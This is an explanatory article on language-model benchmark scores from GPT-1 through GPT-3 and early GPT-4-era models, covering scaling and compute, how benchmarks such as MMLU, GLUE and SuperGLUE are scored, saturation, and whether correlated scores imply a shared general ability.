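# Benchmark progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4: why scores rose together, and what changed when training became targeted

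## What benchmarks measure and what a general rise would mean

GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are language models that the American company OpenAI developed between 2018 and early 2023. Researchers compare such models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and over those years scores rose on many benchmarks that had little to do with one another. From late 2023, developers increasingly shaped training around tests and chosen tasks, which makes it harder to tell what a rise in one score shows about the others. Interpreting these scores requires some idea of how a language model is made and how a benchmark scores its answers. It also requires distinguishing three claims about rising scores that writers often confuse.

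### Language models and their training

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Their collection of web pages contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, so a token averaged about seven tenths of a word. A language model calculates the probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest version of GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters.

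Pretraining sets the model's parameters. The model receives text from a very large collection and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch, the training procedure shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. The text needs no labels, so almost any text will do. The loss measures the average error of these predictions. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of one tenth gives 2.30, and guessing uniformly over the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives 10.8. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls smoothly as models, data and computation grow together.

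Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues derived a rule of thumb for it:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so 2 operations per parameter. The procedure then runs backwards through the same calculation to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations and so adds 4. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives N as 174.6 billion and D as 300 billion for the largest GPT-3, so C is about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need ten years to do this. The smallest GPT-3, with 125 million parameters and the same number of tokens, took about 1,400 times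 less computation.

The rule is approximate. It ignores the attention operation, which relates tokens to earlier ones. Brown and colleagues estimate that this operation usually accounts for less than 10% of the total compute in the models they compared. Researchers also disagree about which parameters to count. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the table that converts tokens into numbers, while *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) counts the parameters in all the linear layers. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses the factor of 6.

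A pretrained model continues text, and there are several ways to get it to perform a task. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, and changes its parameters. Few-shot testing leaves the parameters unchanged. The tester puts worked examples into the prompt (the text that the model is to continue), followed by a new case without its answer. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples. Zero-shot testing uses only an instruction or the bare question. The choice of method greatly affects what a score means, since a fine-tuned model has been trained on the task, while a model under few-shot testing has at most encountered similar material in its pretraining text.

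Post-training is all training after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on a single task, instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and good replies), learning from people's preferences between replies, and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the procedure strengthens whatever led to successful ones.

### From answers to a score

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark known as MMLU. It has 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions from freely available sources such as practice exams. To test GPT-3, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote a prompt that named the subject, gave up to five questions with their answers, and ended with the test question and the word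 "Answer:". They counted whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability as its answer. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

Other benchmarks are scored differently. Where the options are whole sentences, Brown and colleagues compared the probability the model assigned to each one, averaged over its tokens so that longer options were not penalized. Where the model writes its own answer, a program checks it for an exact match or for overlap with a reference answer. The score depends on the procedure as well as the questions. On MMLU, the same GPT-3 model scored 43.9% with worked examples in the prompt and about 37.7% without them.

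MMLU questions have four options, so guessing yields 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 in four sizes. The models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, hardly better than guessing. The largest model scored 43.9%, about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score. People without special training, recruited online, scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated expert performance at 89.8%. The three smaller models also differed in loss, but MMLU could not detect this difference because it counts only whether the most probable letter is correct, so a model can improve without scoring higher if a wrong letter remains the most probable.

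Benchmarks can also fail to distinguish models at the upper end. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. If the best models are indistinguishable but score well below that ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, and a new kind of model may still score higher. Reaching the human score does not by itself mean that a benchmark is saturated, because models can pass that score and still differ clearly from one another.

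How well a test can distinguish two models depends on its number of questions. If a model answers a share s of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is roughly √(s(1 − s)/n). Suppose two models score 95% and 97% on a test of 500 questions. Their standard errors are about 1.0 and 0.8 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points. The 2-point gap is less than the roughly 2.4 points required by the usual 95% criterion. Akhtar and colleagues are more cautious and replace n with its square root, so that the few very large benchmarks do not dominate their comparison. By their measure, nearly half of 60 well-known benchmarks showed saturation.

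Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, complains that researchers often report benchmark scores as if they were the same thing as abilities. Social scientists call an ability such as mathematical reasoning a construct, a quantity that researchers cannot measure directly and must infer from imperfect indicators. A benchmark's answer key may contain errors. A model may have seen the questions during training, or may fail when someone changes the names in an arithmetic problem. The natural remedy is to use many benchmarks and examine how their results correlate.

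### Correlation between benchmarks

In this invented example, a developer released four models, A to D, in that order. The models' scores on three tests are percentages.

| Model | History | Arithmetic | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 55 | 40 |
| D | 75 | 70 | 60 |

The correlation r between two tests runs from −1 to 1. The calculation for history and arithmetic starts by multiplying each model's distance from the average on one test by its distance from the average on the other. Model A is 22.5 points below average in history and 25 below in arithmetic, which gives 562.5. The four models' products add up to 1,275. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances, about 1,277, gives an r of 0.998. For each of the other two pairs of tests, r is about 0.99. A value near 1 means that models above average on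 one test are above average on the other by corresponding amounts. A value near 0 means that one score is no help in a straight-line prediction of the other.

If arithmetic were easier and every model gained 20 points on it, r would be the same, because correlation doesn't depend on the general level of the scores. The choice of models does affect r. Four models that span a wide range of sizes will tend to line up as these do, but four models all about as good as C might differ only by accident of data or design, so r could be almost anything. Small samples add to the uncertainty. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the correlation between HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, is only 0.04, but the calculation allowed pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common.

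When all the correlations in a set of tests are high, most of the table can be reproduced from a single number per model. In the invented table, the average over the three tests (20, 33, 52 and 68) works quite well. Statisticians have better ways of finding such a number, and they call the dimension behind it a general factor. The idea dates to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in seemingly unrelated ones, and proposed a general intelligence to explain this.

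A strong general factor makes it harder to measure specific abilities. Kearns points out that two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with a test of history trivia. If they do not, the scores give no evidence of a mathematical ability distinct from a general tendency to do well on benchmarks.

### Three claims about rising scores

People who talk of models "getting better at everything" may mean any of the following:

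1. Rising scores: over time, scores go up on many tests.
2. Correlated scores: models that do well on one test do well on the others, so that a general factor describes the results.
3. Shared ability: one underlying ability causes the performance on all the tests.

Scores can rise without being correlated, although in the invented table they do both. Suppose model A scores 30 on all three tests and the next three models are specialists. B scores 70 in history, C in arithmetic and D in coding, and each scores 30 on the other two tests. The record on every test has risen from 30 to 70, but the correlation between any two tests is −0.33, because each model that scores 70 on one test scores 30 on the others. A reader who saw only the record scores could not tell that no single model had improved on all three tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index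 of general capability, warns that highly specialised models may score low on the index even if they are strong in their own field.

Human testing provides a real example. Average IQ scores rose by two to four points a decade through the twentieth century, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that in Austria between 2005 and 2018, scores rose while the correlations between tests weakened. In *To g or Not to g?*, a study of children aged 7 to 15, the gains on eight of eleven subtests differed modestly from those expected from the general factor. The Austrian correlations weakened but did not disappear, so this case is milder than that of the three specialists. Still, the average score and the strength of the general factor are evidently separate quantities that can move in opposite directions.

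Inferring a shared ability from correlated scores is more tempting. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, the human general factor is usually interpreted as a real attribute that causes test performance. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) makes a similar but hedged inference about models: because scores on question answering, summarisation and sentiment analysis vary together, those tasks "appear to rely on the same underlying ability".

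The scores in the first table, with their correlations of 0.99, could occur even if no two tests measured a common ability. The models might keep history, arithmetic and code entirely apart, in different parameters that learn from different portions of the training text. Scores could still rise together if each model from B to D was larger than the one before and trained on more text of every kind. This could be true of real models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), which examined 591 models on 12 tests, found a general factor that correlates with the number of parameters, and Kearns argues that such factors are often proxies for model size.

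Psychologists have argued over the same step for a century. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares two kinds of summary number. The factor behind readings from a set of mediocre thermometers in many places is temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index also summarises figures that move together, but it does not cause them. A general factor could be of either kind, and we cannot tell which from the correlations.

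They describe two ways in which positive correlations can arise without a general ability. On the sampling account, which goes back to Godfrey Thomson in 1916, the mind has a great many elementary processes and each test draws on some of them. Any two tests overlap in part, and so their scores correlate. On the mutualism account, abilities start out independent and help one another to grow, as vocabulary helps reasoning and reasoning helps vocabulary. Its equation for the growth of ability xᵢ is

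dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

with the sum over all other abilities j. In the first term the ability grows by itself, at a rate aᵢ, until it levels off at a limit Kᵢ. In the second it gains from the other abilities according to the strengths Mᵢⱼ. The limits Kᵢ can be wholly uncorrelated from one ability to the next, so that there is no single source of differences between people, and the finished abilities will still correlate. If all the strengths are equal, the model implies exactly the same pattern of covariances as a single factor on which every test depends equally. More test scores of the same kind could never decide between them.

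A better test is to train model B further on arithmetic alone, then test it again on history and coding. If the three subjects are separate, only arithmetic should improve. Improvement on untrained tasks is called transfer. It would be evidence against separate subjects, but it could come either from a shared ability or from the subjects helping one another. A lack of transfer would not prove that the subjects are separate, because the extra training may have taught tricks that work on arithmetic tests without improving any deeper ability.

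Scores on one test can predict scores on another only if they are correlated, not merely rising, and new models are developed in roughly the same way as the old ones. If the correlation came from scaling everything up at once, a developer who trains hard on a few chosen tasks can raise those scores without raising the others. If such training strengthened a shared ability, the gains would carry over to tasks that nobody had trained for or tested. Correlations remain strong. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. The open questions are which of the three claims held from GPT-1 to GPT-4, why they held, and which hold now that training may target high scores directly.

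## 2018 to 2019: from one model per task to one model for many

Before 2018, researchers normally built a separate system for each language task, such as judging film reviews or answering questions about a passage. People labelled thousands of examples for each task, and researchers trained a neural network on most of them and tested it on the rest. Kearns traces this convention to the American defence research agency DARPA, which adopted it in the late 1980s. Networks for different tasks might have nothing in common, so progress on one task was no reason to expect progress on another. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) observed that most models for text longer than a single word suited only one task and struggled with text unlike their training data.

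Researchers had long given networks for different tasks the same word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words and that a separate program had learned from unlabelled text. ELMo, a 2018 system, took these numbers from a language model, so a word's representation depended on the sentence around it. The rest of each network remained specific to its task, and the benefits were uneven. When Wang and colleagues added ELMo to a simple network trained separately for each task, its score for recognising grammatical sentences rose from 15.7 to 35.0, but its score for telling whether a sentence contains the answer to a question fell from 75.7 to 71.7.

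GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is designed to reward models that carry knowledge from one task to another. It combines nine existing English datasets, each with its own task. In two tasks, the model judges a single text, deciding whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a film review is positive. In three, it judges how close two sentences are in meaning. The other four are inference tasks, most of which involve deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The datasets have between 634 and 393,000 training examples each. GLUE deliberately includes small datasets because a model that learns only from those few examples should do badly. The GLUE score is a plain average over the nine tasks, although they are scored in different units. Guessing earns 0 on the grammar task and about 50 on a balanced two-way choice. The best system at launch scored 70.0.

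### GPT-1

*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* introduced GPT-1 in 2018. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pretrained one network on 100 passes through BooksCorpus, a collection of over 7,000 unpublished books in genres such as fantasy and romance. They chose books because long unbroken passages let a model learn to use distant context. The network is a 12-layer Transformer, a design built around the attention operation.

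GPT-1 has about 117 million parameters, according to the table of model sizes in the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). It was trained on BooksCorpus, which *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) puts at 800 million words, for 100 passes. If a token is again about seven tenths of a word, the rule C ≈ 6ND gives roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for pretraining, about four thousand times less than for the largest GPT-3.

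For each task, the researchers added a small output layer to the pretrained network and trained both on the task's labelled examples, usually for three passes. They rewrote each input as a single string of tokens rather than redesigning the network. For an inference question, the string contained the first sentence, a dividing marker and the second sentence, and the output layer converted the network's final state into probabilities for the possible answers. For a multiple-choice question, the network processed the passage and question once with each answer, and a final step compared the results. This fine-tuning still produced a separate model for each task, but all of them started from the same pretrained parameters.

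The table gives the results on all twelve datasets, next to the best earlier result that the researchers list for each.

| Dataset | Task | Earlier best | GPT-1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | is the sentence grammatical? | 35.0 | 45.4 | +10.4 |
| Story Cloze | choose the right ending of a story | 77.6 | 86.5 | +8.9 |
| QNLI | does the sentence contain the answer? | 82.3 | 88.1 | +5.8 |
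| RACE | school reading exams | 53.3 | 59.0 | +5.7 |
| SciTail | inference, science exams | 83.3 | 88.3 | +5.0 |
| QQP | are two Quora questions equivalent? | 66.1 | 70.3 | +4.2 |
| MNLI | inference, many kinds of text | 80.6 | 82.1 | +1.5 |
| STS-B | how similar are two sentences? | 81.0 | 82.0 | +1.0 |
| SNLI | inference, image captions | 89.3 | 89.9 | +0.6 |
| SST-2 | is the film review positive? | 93.2 | 91.3 | −1.9 |
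| MRPC | are two news sentences equivalent? | 86.0 | 82.3 | −3.7 |
| RTE | inference, news | 61.7 | 56.0 | −5.7 |

The earlier records came from various systems, some of them ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks. One pretrained network beat nine of the twelve, which was remarkable, though its worst result, on RTE, was not far above guessing. RTE has only about 2,500 training examples. On GLUE as a whole, GPT-1 scored 72.8 and the best earlier system 68.9, a gain of 3.9 points, although the paper's introduction gives the gain as 5.5.

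To measure how much pretraining on books contributed, Radford and colleagues trained the same network on the labelled examples alone. Its average score over eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 59.9. It did worse on every task, with drops ranging from 51 points on STS-B and 26.5 on CoLA to 2.9 on MRPC and 2.2 on RTE.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on why tasks might improve together. They suspected that a language model learns to perform tasks because doing so helps it predict text. To check, they tested the model at successive points during pretraining, before any fine-tuning, and used its next-token probabilities to get answers for four tasks. For a film review, they added the word "very" at the end and checked whether "positive" or "negative" was more likely to come next. They judged a sentence grammatical if the average log-probability of its tokens exceeded a threshold. For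 the reading exams, they chose the answer with the highest average log-probability given the passage and question. For an ambiguous pronoun, they substituted each candidate and chose the one that made the rest of the sentence more probable.

Performance on these tasks rose steadily during pretraining, though the network had seen no labelled examples of any of them. This is early evidence that next-token training alone raises several scores at once. The researchers' curves, which scale each score between guessing and the best previous result, only compare a network with its own earlier states, so they are weaker evidence about how the skills are related.

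### BERT and the human baselines

Researchers at Google introduced BERT in October 2018. Its training procedure selects 15% of the tokens, hides most of those, and has the network predict the originals from the words on both sides, whereas GPT-1 predicts each token only from those before it. BERT also learns to tell whether one passage followed another in the original document. Devlin and colleagues added English Wikipedia to the books used to train GPT-1, for a total of 3.3 billion words. They trained one model with 110 million parameters, to match GPT-1 in size, and another with 340 million. The larger model scored 80.5 on GLUE, against 72.8 for GPT-1. The smaller one also beat GPT-1 on all eight GLUE tasks they compared. They excluded the smallest GLUE dataset as defective.

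The BERT paper also compares six versions of the model with different dimensions, from 3 to 24 layers, trained by otherwise the same procedure. Their loss at predicting hidden words ranged from about 1.76 down to 1.17. From the model with the highest loss to the one with the lowest, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.6% on MNLI, from 79.8% to 87.8% on MRPC and from 88.4% to 93.7% on SST-2, and each reduction in loss came with an improvement on all three. The correlation between scores on any two of these benchmarks is at least 0.98. The pattern is as regular as the one in the invented table of history, arithmetic and coding scores, and it is open to the same doubt, because the six models differ only in their dimensions.

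Fine-tuned models were now near the level of people on several tests. SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, is usually scored by F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. An ensemble of BERT models scored 93.2 on the original version, where people scored 91.2. On a second version, which includes questions the passage does not answer, BERT scored 83.1 and people scored 89.5.

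GLUE had no human score until Nangia and Bowman (2019) estimated one in *Human vs. Muppet*. They hired online workers, gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 test questions. The workers scored 87.1, compared with 83.9 for the best model on 24 May 2019. By early July the best model score was 88.4, according to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), so models had passed this human baseline little more than a year after the benchmark appeared. However, the best model beat the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks. On a separate set of sentence pairs that experts had written to test things like negation and quantifiers, models reached a correlation of 0.42 with the right answers, compared with 0.80 for people.

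Wang and colleagues responded with SuperGLUE, a harder collection of eight tasks. It keeps the two hardest tasks from GLUE and adds others, including reading comprehension, choosing between possible causes of an event, and deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. To select tasks, they tested BERT and human workers on candidates and discarded those that BERT already did well or that people needed long training to do. Some of the initial gap between people and models therefore came from how the tasks were selected.

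Models quickly saturated SuperGLUE too, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), which also disputes the human scores that researchers compared them with. Some of those scores come from majority votes on 100 test questions per task. If people answer 90% of 100 questions correctly, the standard error is 3 points, so a lead of a point or two doesn't show that a model has surpassed humans.

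### Pretraining and practice in the same score

Nangia and Bowman's workers had 20 practice examples for each task, while BERT trained on as many as 393,000. BERT's lead over the workers was largest on the Quora question pairs, at about 12 points of F1, after training on 364,000 examples. Nangia and Bowman found it difficult to write concise instructions that matched the labels in that dataset. BERT may have learned patterns in how the pairs were labelled that have little to do with understanding questions.

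To see how much the practice mattered, they fine-tuned the larger BERT again with fewer examples:

| Examples per task | GLUE score | MNLI | CoLA | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, all | 80.5 | 86.7 | 60.5 | 92.7 |
| BERT, at most 5,000 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 57.6 | 89.2 |
| BERT, at most 1,000 | 70.7 | 66.5 | 49.0 | 86.6 |
| BERT, at most 500 | 68.5 | 61.8 | 37.2 | 85.7 |
| People, 20 | 87.1 | 92.0 | 66.4 | 91.2 |

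With at most 500 examples per task, BERT did nearly as well as the best system at GLUE's launch had done with the full training sets, which shows how much it had gained from pretraining. The remaining 12 points depended on more training on the kinds of questions in the test. The fall on QNLI may have been small because both that dataset and much of BERT's pretraining text come from Wikipedia.

MNLI and RTE both test whether one sentence follows from another. People scored about the same on both, with 92.0 on MNLI and 93.6 on RTE, but BERT scored 86.7 on MNLI and 70.1 on RTE. If these scores measured an ability to draw inferences, BERT's should have been close together too. The obvious difference between the tasks is that MNLI has more than 150 times as many training examples. A variant of BERT trained jointly on the sentence-pair tasks scored 85.1 on RTE, probably because it could use what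 it had learned from MNLI.

A GLUE score in 2019 reflected both a general gain from pretraining and the effect of training on the benchmark's own examples. That training was legitimate, as the benchmark supplied the examples for that purpose. Developers later trained towards tests in less visible ways. But even legitimate training makes these scores hard to use as evidence of a general rise in ability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) notes that researchers had nonetheless come to treat the two collections as a general marker of progress in the field.

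### GPT-2 without fine-tuning

The obvious remedy was to test a model without first training it on the task. Radford and colleagues explained in the GPT-2 paper why this might work. A system for a single task needs to estimate the probability of an output given an input, p(output | input). A general system also has to account for the task, p(output | input, task), because the right output for an English sentence depends on whether the user wants a translation or a summary. Ordinary text can express the task, the input and the output. For example, some web pages have the phrase "which translates as" between French and English text, and a model that predicts such pages well has to some extent learned to translate.

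Training one model for many tasks called for varied text. The researchers collected pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, keeping only links with a net approval score of at least 3. This gave them just over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They removed Wikipedia because so many tests draw on it. They trained four models on this collection, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1,542 million parameters. The name GPT-2 originally referred only to the largest.

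"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the 2019 paper that introduced GPT-2, describes all its tests as zero-shot, although the prompts for translation and factual questions included worked examples. The largest model's results varied widely from task to task.

| Test | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: last word of a passage | 52.7%, or 63.2% with a word filter | 59.2%, earlier best |
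| CoQA: questions about a document, F1 | 55 | 89, people |
| News summaries, average ROUGE | 21.4 | 21.0, three random sentences; 32.8, best system |
| English to French, BLEU | 5 | slightly more, word-by-word substitution |
| French to English, BLEU | 11.5 | 33.5, best system without translated training text |
| Natural Questions: factual questions | 4.1% | 30–50%, systems that search documents |

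(ROUGE and BLEU measure the overlap between a model's text and human summaries or translations.)

GPT-2's clearest success was on LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage. People need at least 50 tokens of context to guess the word, and earlier language models had reached only 19% accuracy. GPT-2 first scored 52.7%. Many of its mistakes were words that could continue the sentence but not end it, so the researchers filtered out very common function words, which raised accuracy to 63.2%. This score is only loosely comparable with the earlier best, because that system could choose only words that occurred in the passage. The four GPT-2 models scored 46.0%, 55.5%, 60.1% and 63.2%, from smallest to largest.

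On CoQA, a set of conversations about documents, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. This was impressive for a model with no such training, but Radford and colleagues noticed that it often used simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document.

To get a summary, the researchers added "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation that often introduces one, after an article. Without this hint the score dropped by 6.4 points, so it did prompt something like summarising. The summaries still scored barely above three sentences picked at random from the article, and they confused details such as the number of cars in a crash. GPT-2's translation results surprised the researchers because they had deliberately removed pages in other languages from the training data. Only about 10 megabytes of French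 remained, some 500 times less than was common in work on translation without parallel texts. GPT-2 was much better at translating into English, where it could draw on its knowledge of the language, than into French.

On factual questions, the smallest model did no better than a baseline that gives the same answer to every "who" question, another to every "where" question, and so on, which is right 1% of the time. The largest model answered 4.1% correctly, 5.3 times as many as the smallest, but still got nearly all the questions wrong. It was more accurate when it was confident, answering 63.1% correctly among the 1% of questions it was most confident about.

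GPT-2 was trained on so much web text that it might have seen the test answers. The researchers searched for eight-word sequences that appeared in both the test sets and the training text. Excluding every LAMBADA example with any overlap lowered accuracy only from 63.2% to 62.9%, and they estimated that overlap added 0.5 to 1 point on CoQA. This check would miss paraphrases, but the overlap it detects explains little of GPT-2's performance.

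### The state of the evidence in 2019

By the end of 2019, there was good reason to believe the first of the three claims about rising scores. Training models to predict text improved results on tasks as different as judging grammar and answering questions, and larger models generally did better. GPT-2 had shown some of these gains without training on the tasks themselves. Radford and colleagues described the improvement with size as roughly log-linear, meaning that multiplying the number of parameters by the same factor brings a similar gain each time. They acknowledged that the trend was much noisier across tasks than for text prediction itself.

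The evidence that scores were correlated came mostly from families of models that shared a design and training text but differed in size, and such models tend to rank in the same order across tests anyway. Comparisons between different designs were less uniform. GPT-1, for example, scored below other models on three tasks. Fine-tuning complicated these comparisons further. To find out whether one score predicted the others more generally, researchers would have needed to test many models from different developers on the same tasks without fine-tuning.

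The third claim, that a single ability lay behind the scores, remained untested, since separate skills could have produced the GPT-2 results just as well. It was also unclear whether scores on the weak tasks would rise as they had on the strong ones. Radford and colleagues called GPT-2's performance without fine-tuning "still far from use-able" in practice and expected that on many tasks it was no better than random. OpenAI could find out whether scale alone would raise those scores by building a larger model. GPT-3, which it tested with worked examples in 2020, had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

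## 2020 to early 2023: scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4

GPT-3 did much better on the tasks where GPT-2 had been weakest. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of the factual questions in Natural Questions correctly, while GPT-3 answered 29.9% with worked examples in the prompt. The BLEU score for French-to-English translation rose from 11.5 to 39.2, and F1 on CoQA, which tests question answering in conversations about documents, rose from 55 to 85. A change in training data, as well as size, probably contributed to the translation gain. OpenAI had tried to keep languages other than English out of GPT-2's training text, but they made up 7% of the words in GPT-3's. To isolate the effect of size, Brown and colleagues needed models that differed in little else.

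### Eight sizes, one recipe

The researchers trained eight GPT-3 models, with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. All eight had essentially the same design and were trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of text. About 60% of it came from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the rest from books and Wikipedia. Only the network's dimensions and a few settings, such as the learning rate, differed between models. The researchers tested every model on more than two dozen existing datasets and several tasks of their own, with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot), one (one-shot), or more than one (few-shot).

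The best-known chart from Brown and colleagues averages accuracy over 42 benchmarks. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that this average rises with model size in all three settings, and fastest with few-shot testing. Brown and colleagues warn against treating it as a rigorous measure. On SuperGLUE, the collection of eight harder language tasks, the average score without examples rose from 40.6 for the smallest model to 58.2 for the largest. With 32 examples per task, it rose from 50.2 to 73.2.

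Few-shot scores rise faster partly because larger models make better use of the examples. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, examples in a fill-in-the-blank format can show that the answer is exactly one word. These examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 42.7% to 22.0% and raised the largest model's from 76.2% to 86.4%. A few-shot curve may therefore rise both because larger models contain more knowledge and because they are better at identifying the task from the prompt.

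The next table gives few-shot results for five of the eight sizes. The first seven rows are typical of the tasks that improved steadily.

| Task | Guessing | 125M | 1.3B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: factual questions | 0 | 7.0 | 32.1 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| HellaSwag: choose the right continuation | 25 | 33.5 | 54.9 | 67.3 | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| Story Cloze: choose the right ending | 50 | 62.3 | 76.1 | 81.2 | 83.0 | 87.7 |
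| WinoGrande: ambiguous pronouns | 50 | 51.3 | 59.1 | 67.4 | 70.0 | 77.7 |
| ARC Challenge: school science | 25 | 25.5 | 36.7 | 43.7 | 44.8 | 51.5 |
| PIQA: everyday physics | 50 | 64.3 | 74.3 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.3 |
| Romanian to English, BLEU | 0 | 1.3 | 29.2 | 34.8 | 37.0 | 39.5 |
| Two-digit addition | 0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow? | 50 | 52.3 | 50.9 | 49.5 | 60.6 | 72.9 |
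| ANLI, round 3: the same, made harder | 33 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 33.9 | 34.5 | 40.2 |
| Spell a reversed word correctly | 0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Addition scores jumped suddenly, while scores in the last three rows hardly improved until the largest model, if at all. ANLI's creators selected its inference questions to be hard for existing models. Every GPT-3 model below the largest scored at chance on it, and the largest closed almost half the gap between chance and the best fine-tuned system. On WiC, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, even the largest model scored 49.4%, and guessing gives 50%. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the question, but none worked well. A fine-tuned BERT with 340 million parameters scored 69.6% on WiC, so a much smaller network could evidently learn the task. Brown and colleagues noticed that WiC,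 RTE and ANLI all require comparing two short texts, and suspected that GPT-3 was generally weak at such comparisons.

These exceptions lower some of the correlations. Across the eight sizes, scores on HellaSwag correlate at 0.99 with those on TriviaQA, at 0.70 with RTE and at only 0.37 with ANLI. Without the largest model, the correlation with ANLI is negative. If nearly every model is guessing on a test, its scores can't correlate strongly with anything, even if the models differ in the ability it is supposed to measure. The high correlations, like those for the BERT models in 2018, come from models that differ in little except size.

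GPT-3 had mixed results against systems that had trained on the task. On TriviaQA, it beat the best fine-tuned model that could not look anything up. On the SuperGLUE test set, it scored 71.8, slightly ahead of BERT-Large at 69.0 but far behind the best system at 89.0. On the high-school reading exams in RACE, it scored 46.8%, while the best system scored 90.0%.

Some of the test questions were in GPT-3's training text. OpenAI had tried to remove them, but a bug in the filter left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues compared scores with and without the suspect questions. They found little effect on most datasets, marked a few doubtful results, such as the one on PIQA, and left out others.

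### Why researchers built broad batteries

By 2020, models scored at or near human level on GLUE and SuperGLUE. They had trained on Wikipedia, thousands of books and a large part of the web, which contain a great deal about law, medicine and chemistry, but the usual tests covered reading skills and the sort of common sense that children have. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that these benchmarks were incomplete and created MMLU, which covers 57 subjects that people have to study. It has no large training set because it is meant to measure what a model learned in pretraining. This also removes the chance to learn quirks in how a dataset's questions were written, a problem that had made GLUE scores harder to interpret. Testing so many subjects was meant to reveal blind spots as well as produce an average.

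The test did expose some weaknesses. GPT-3 scored 43.9% overall, but its subject scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, barely above guessing. Nine of its ten worst subjects were scientific or mathematical and involved calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could complete a description of the order of operations in arithmetic but got (1 + 1) × 2 wrong. It also did poorly in law and moral judgement.

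BIG-bench followed in 2022 and is broader still, with more than 200 tasks from hundreds of contributors. Its paper is subtitled "Quantifying and extrapolating the capabilities of language models." Extrapolation requires tasks that current models fail, so that later models have room to improve, and enough variety that the trend does not depend on a single task.

MMLU became the more widely quoted of the two. In the table below, GPT-3.5 is OpenAI's model between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM are versions of Google's PaLM.

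| Model | MMLU score | Additional training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 43.9% | none |
| UnifiedQA | 48.9% | fine-tuned on other sets of questions |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0% | post-training |
| U-PaLM | 70.7% | brief continued training |
| Flan-PaLM | 75.2% | instruction tuning |
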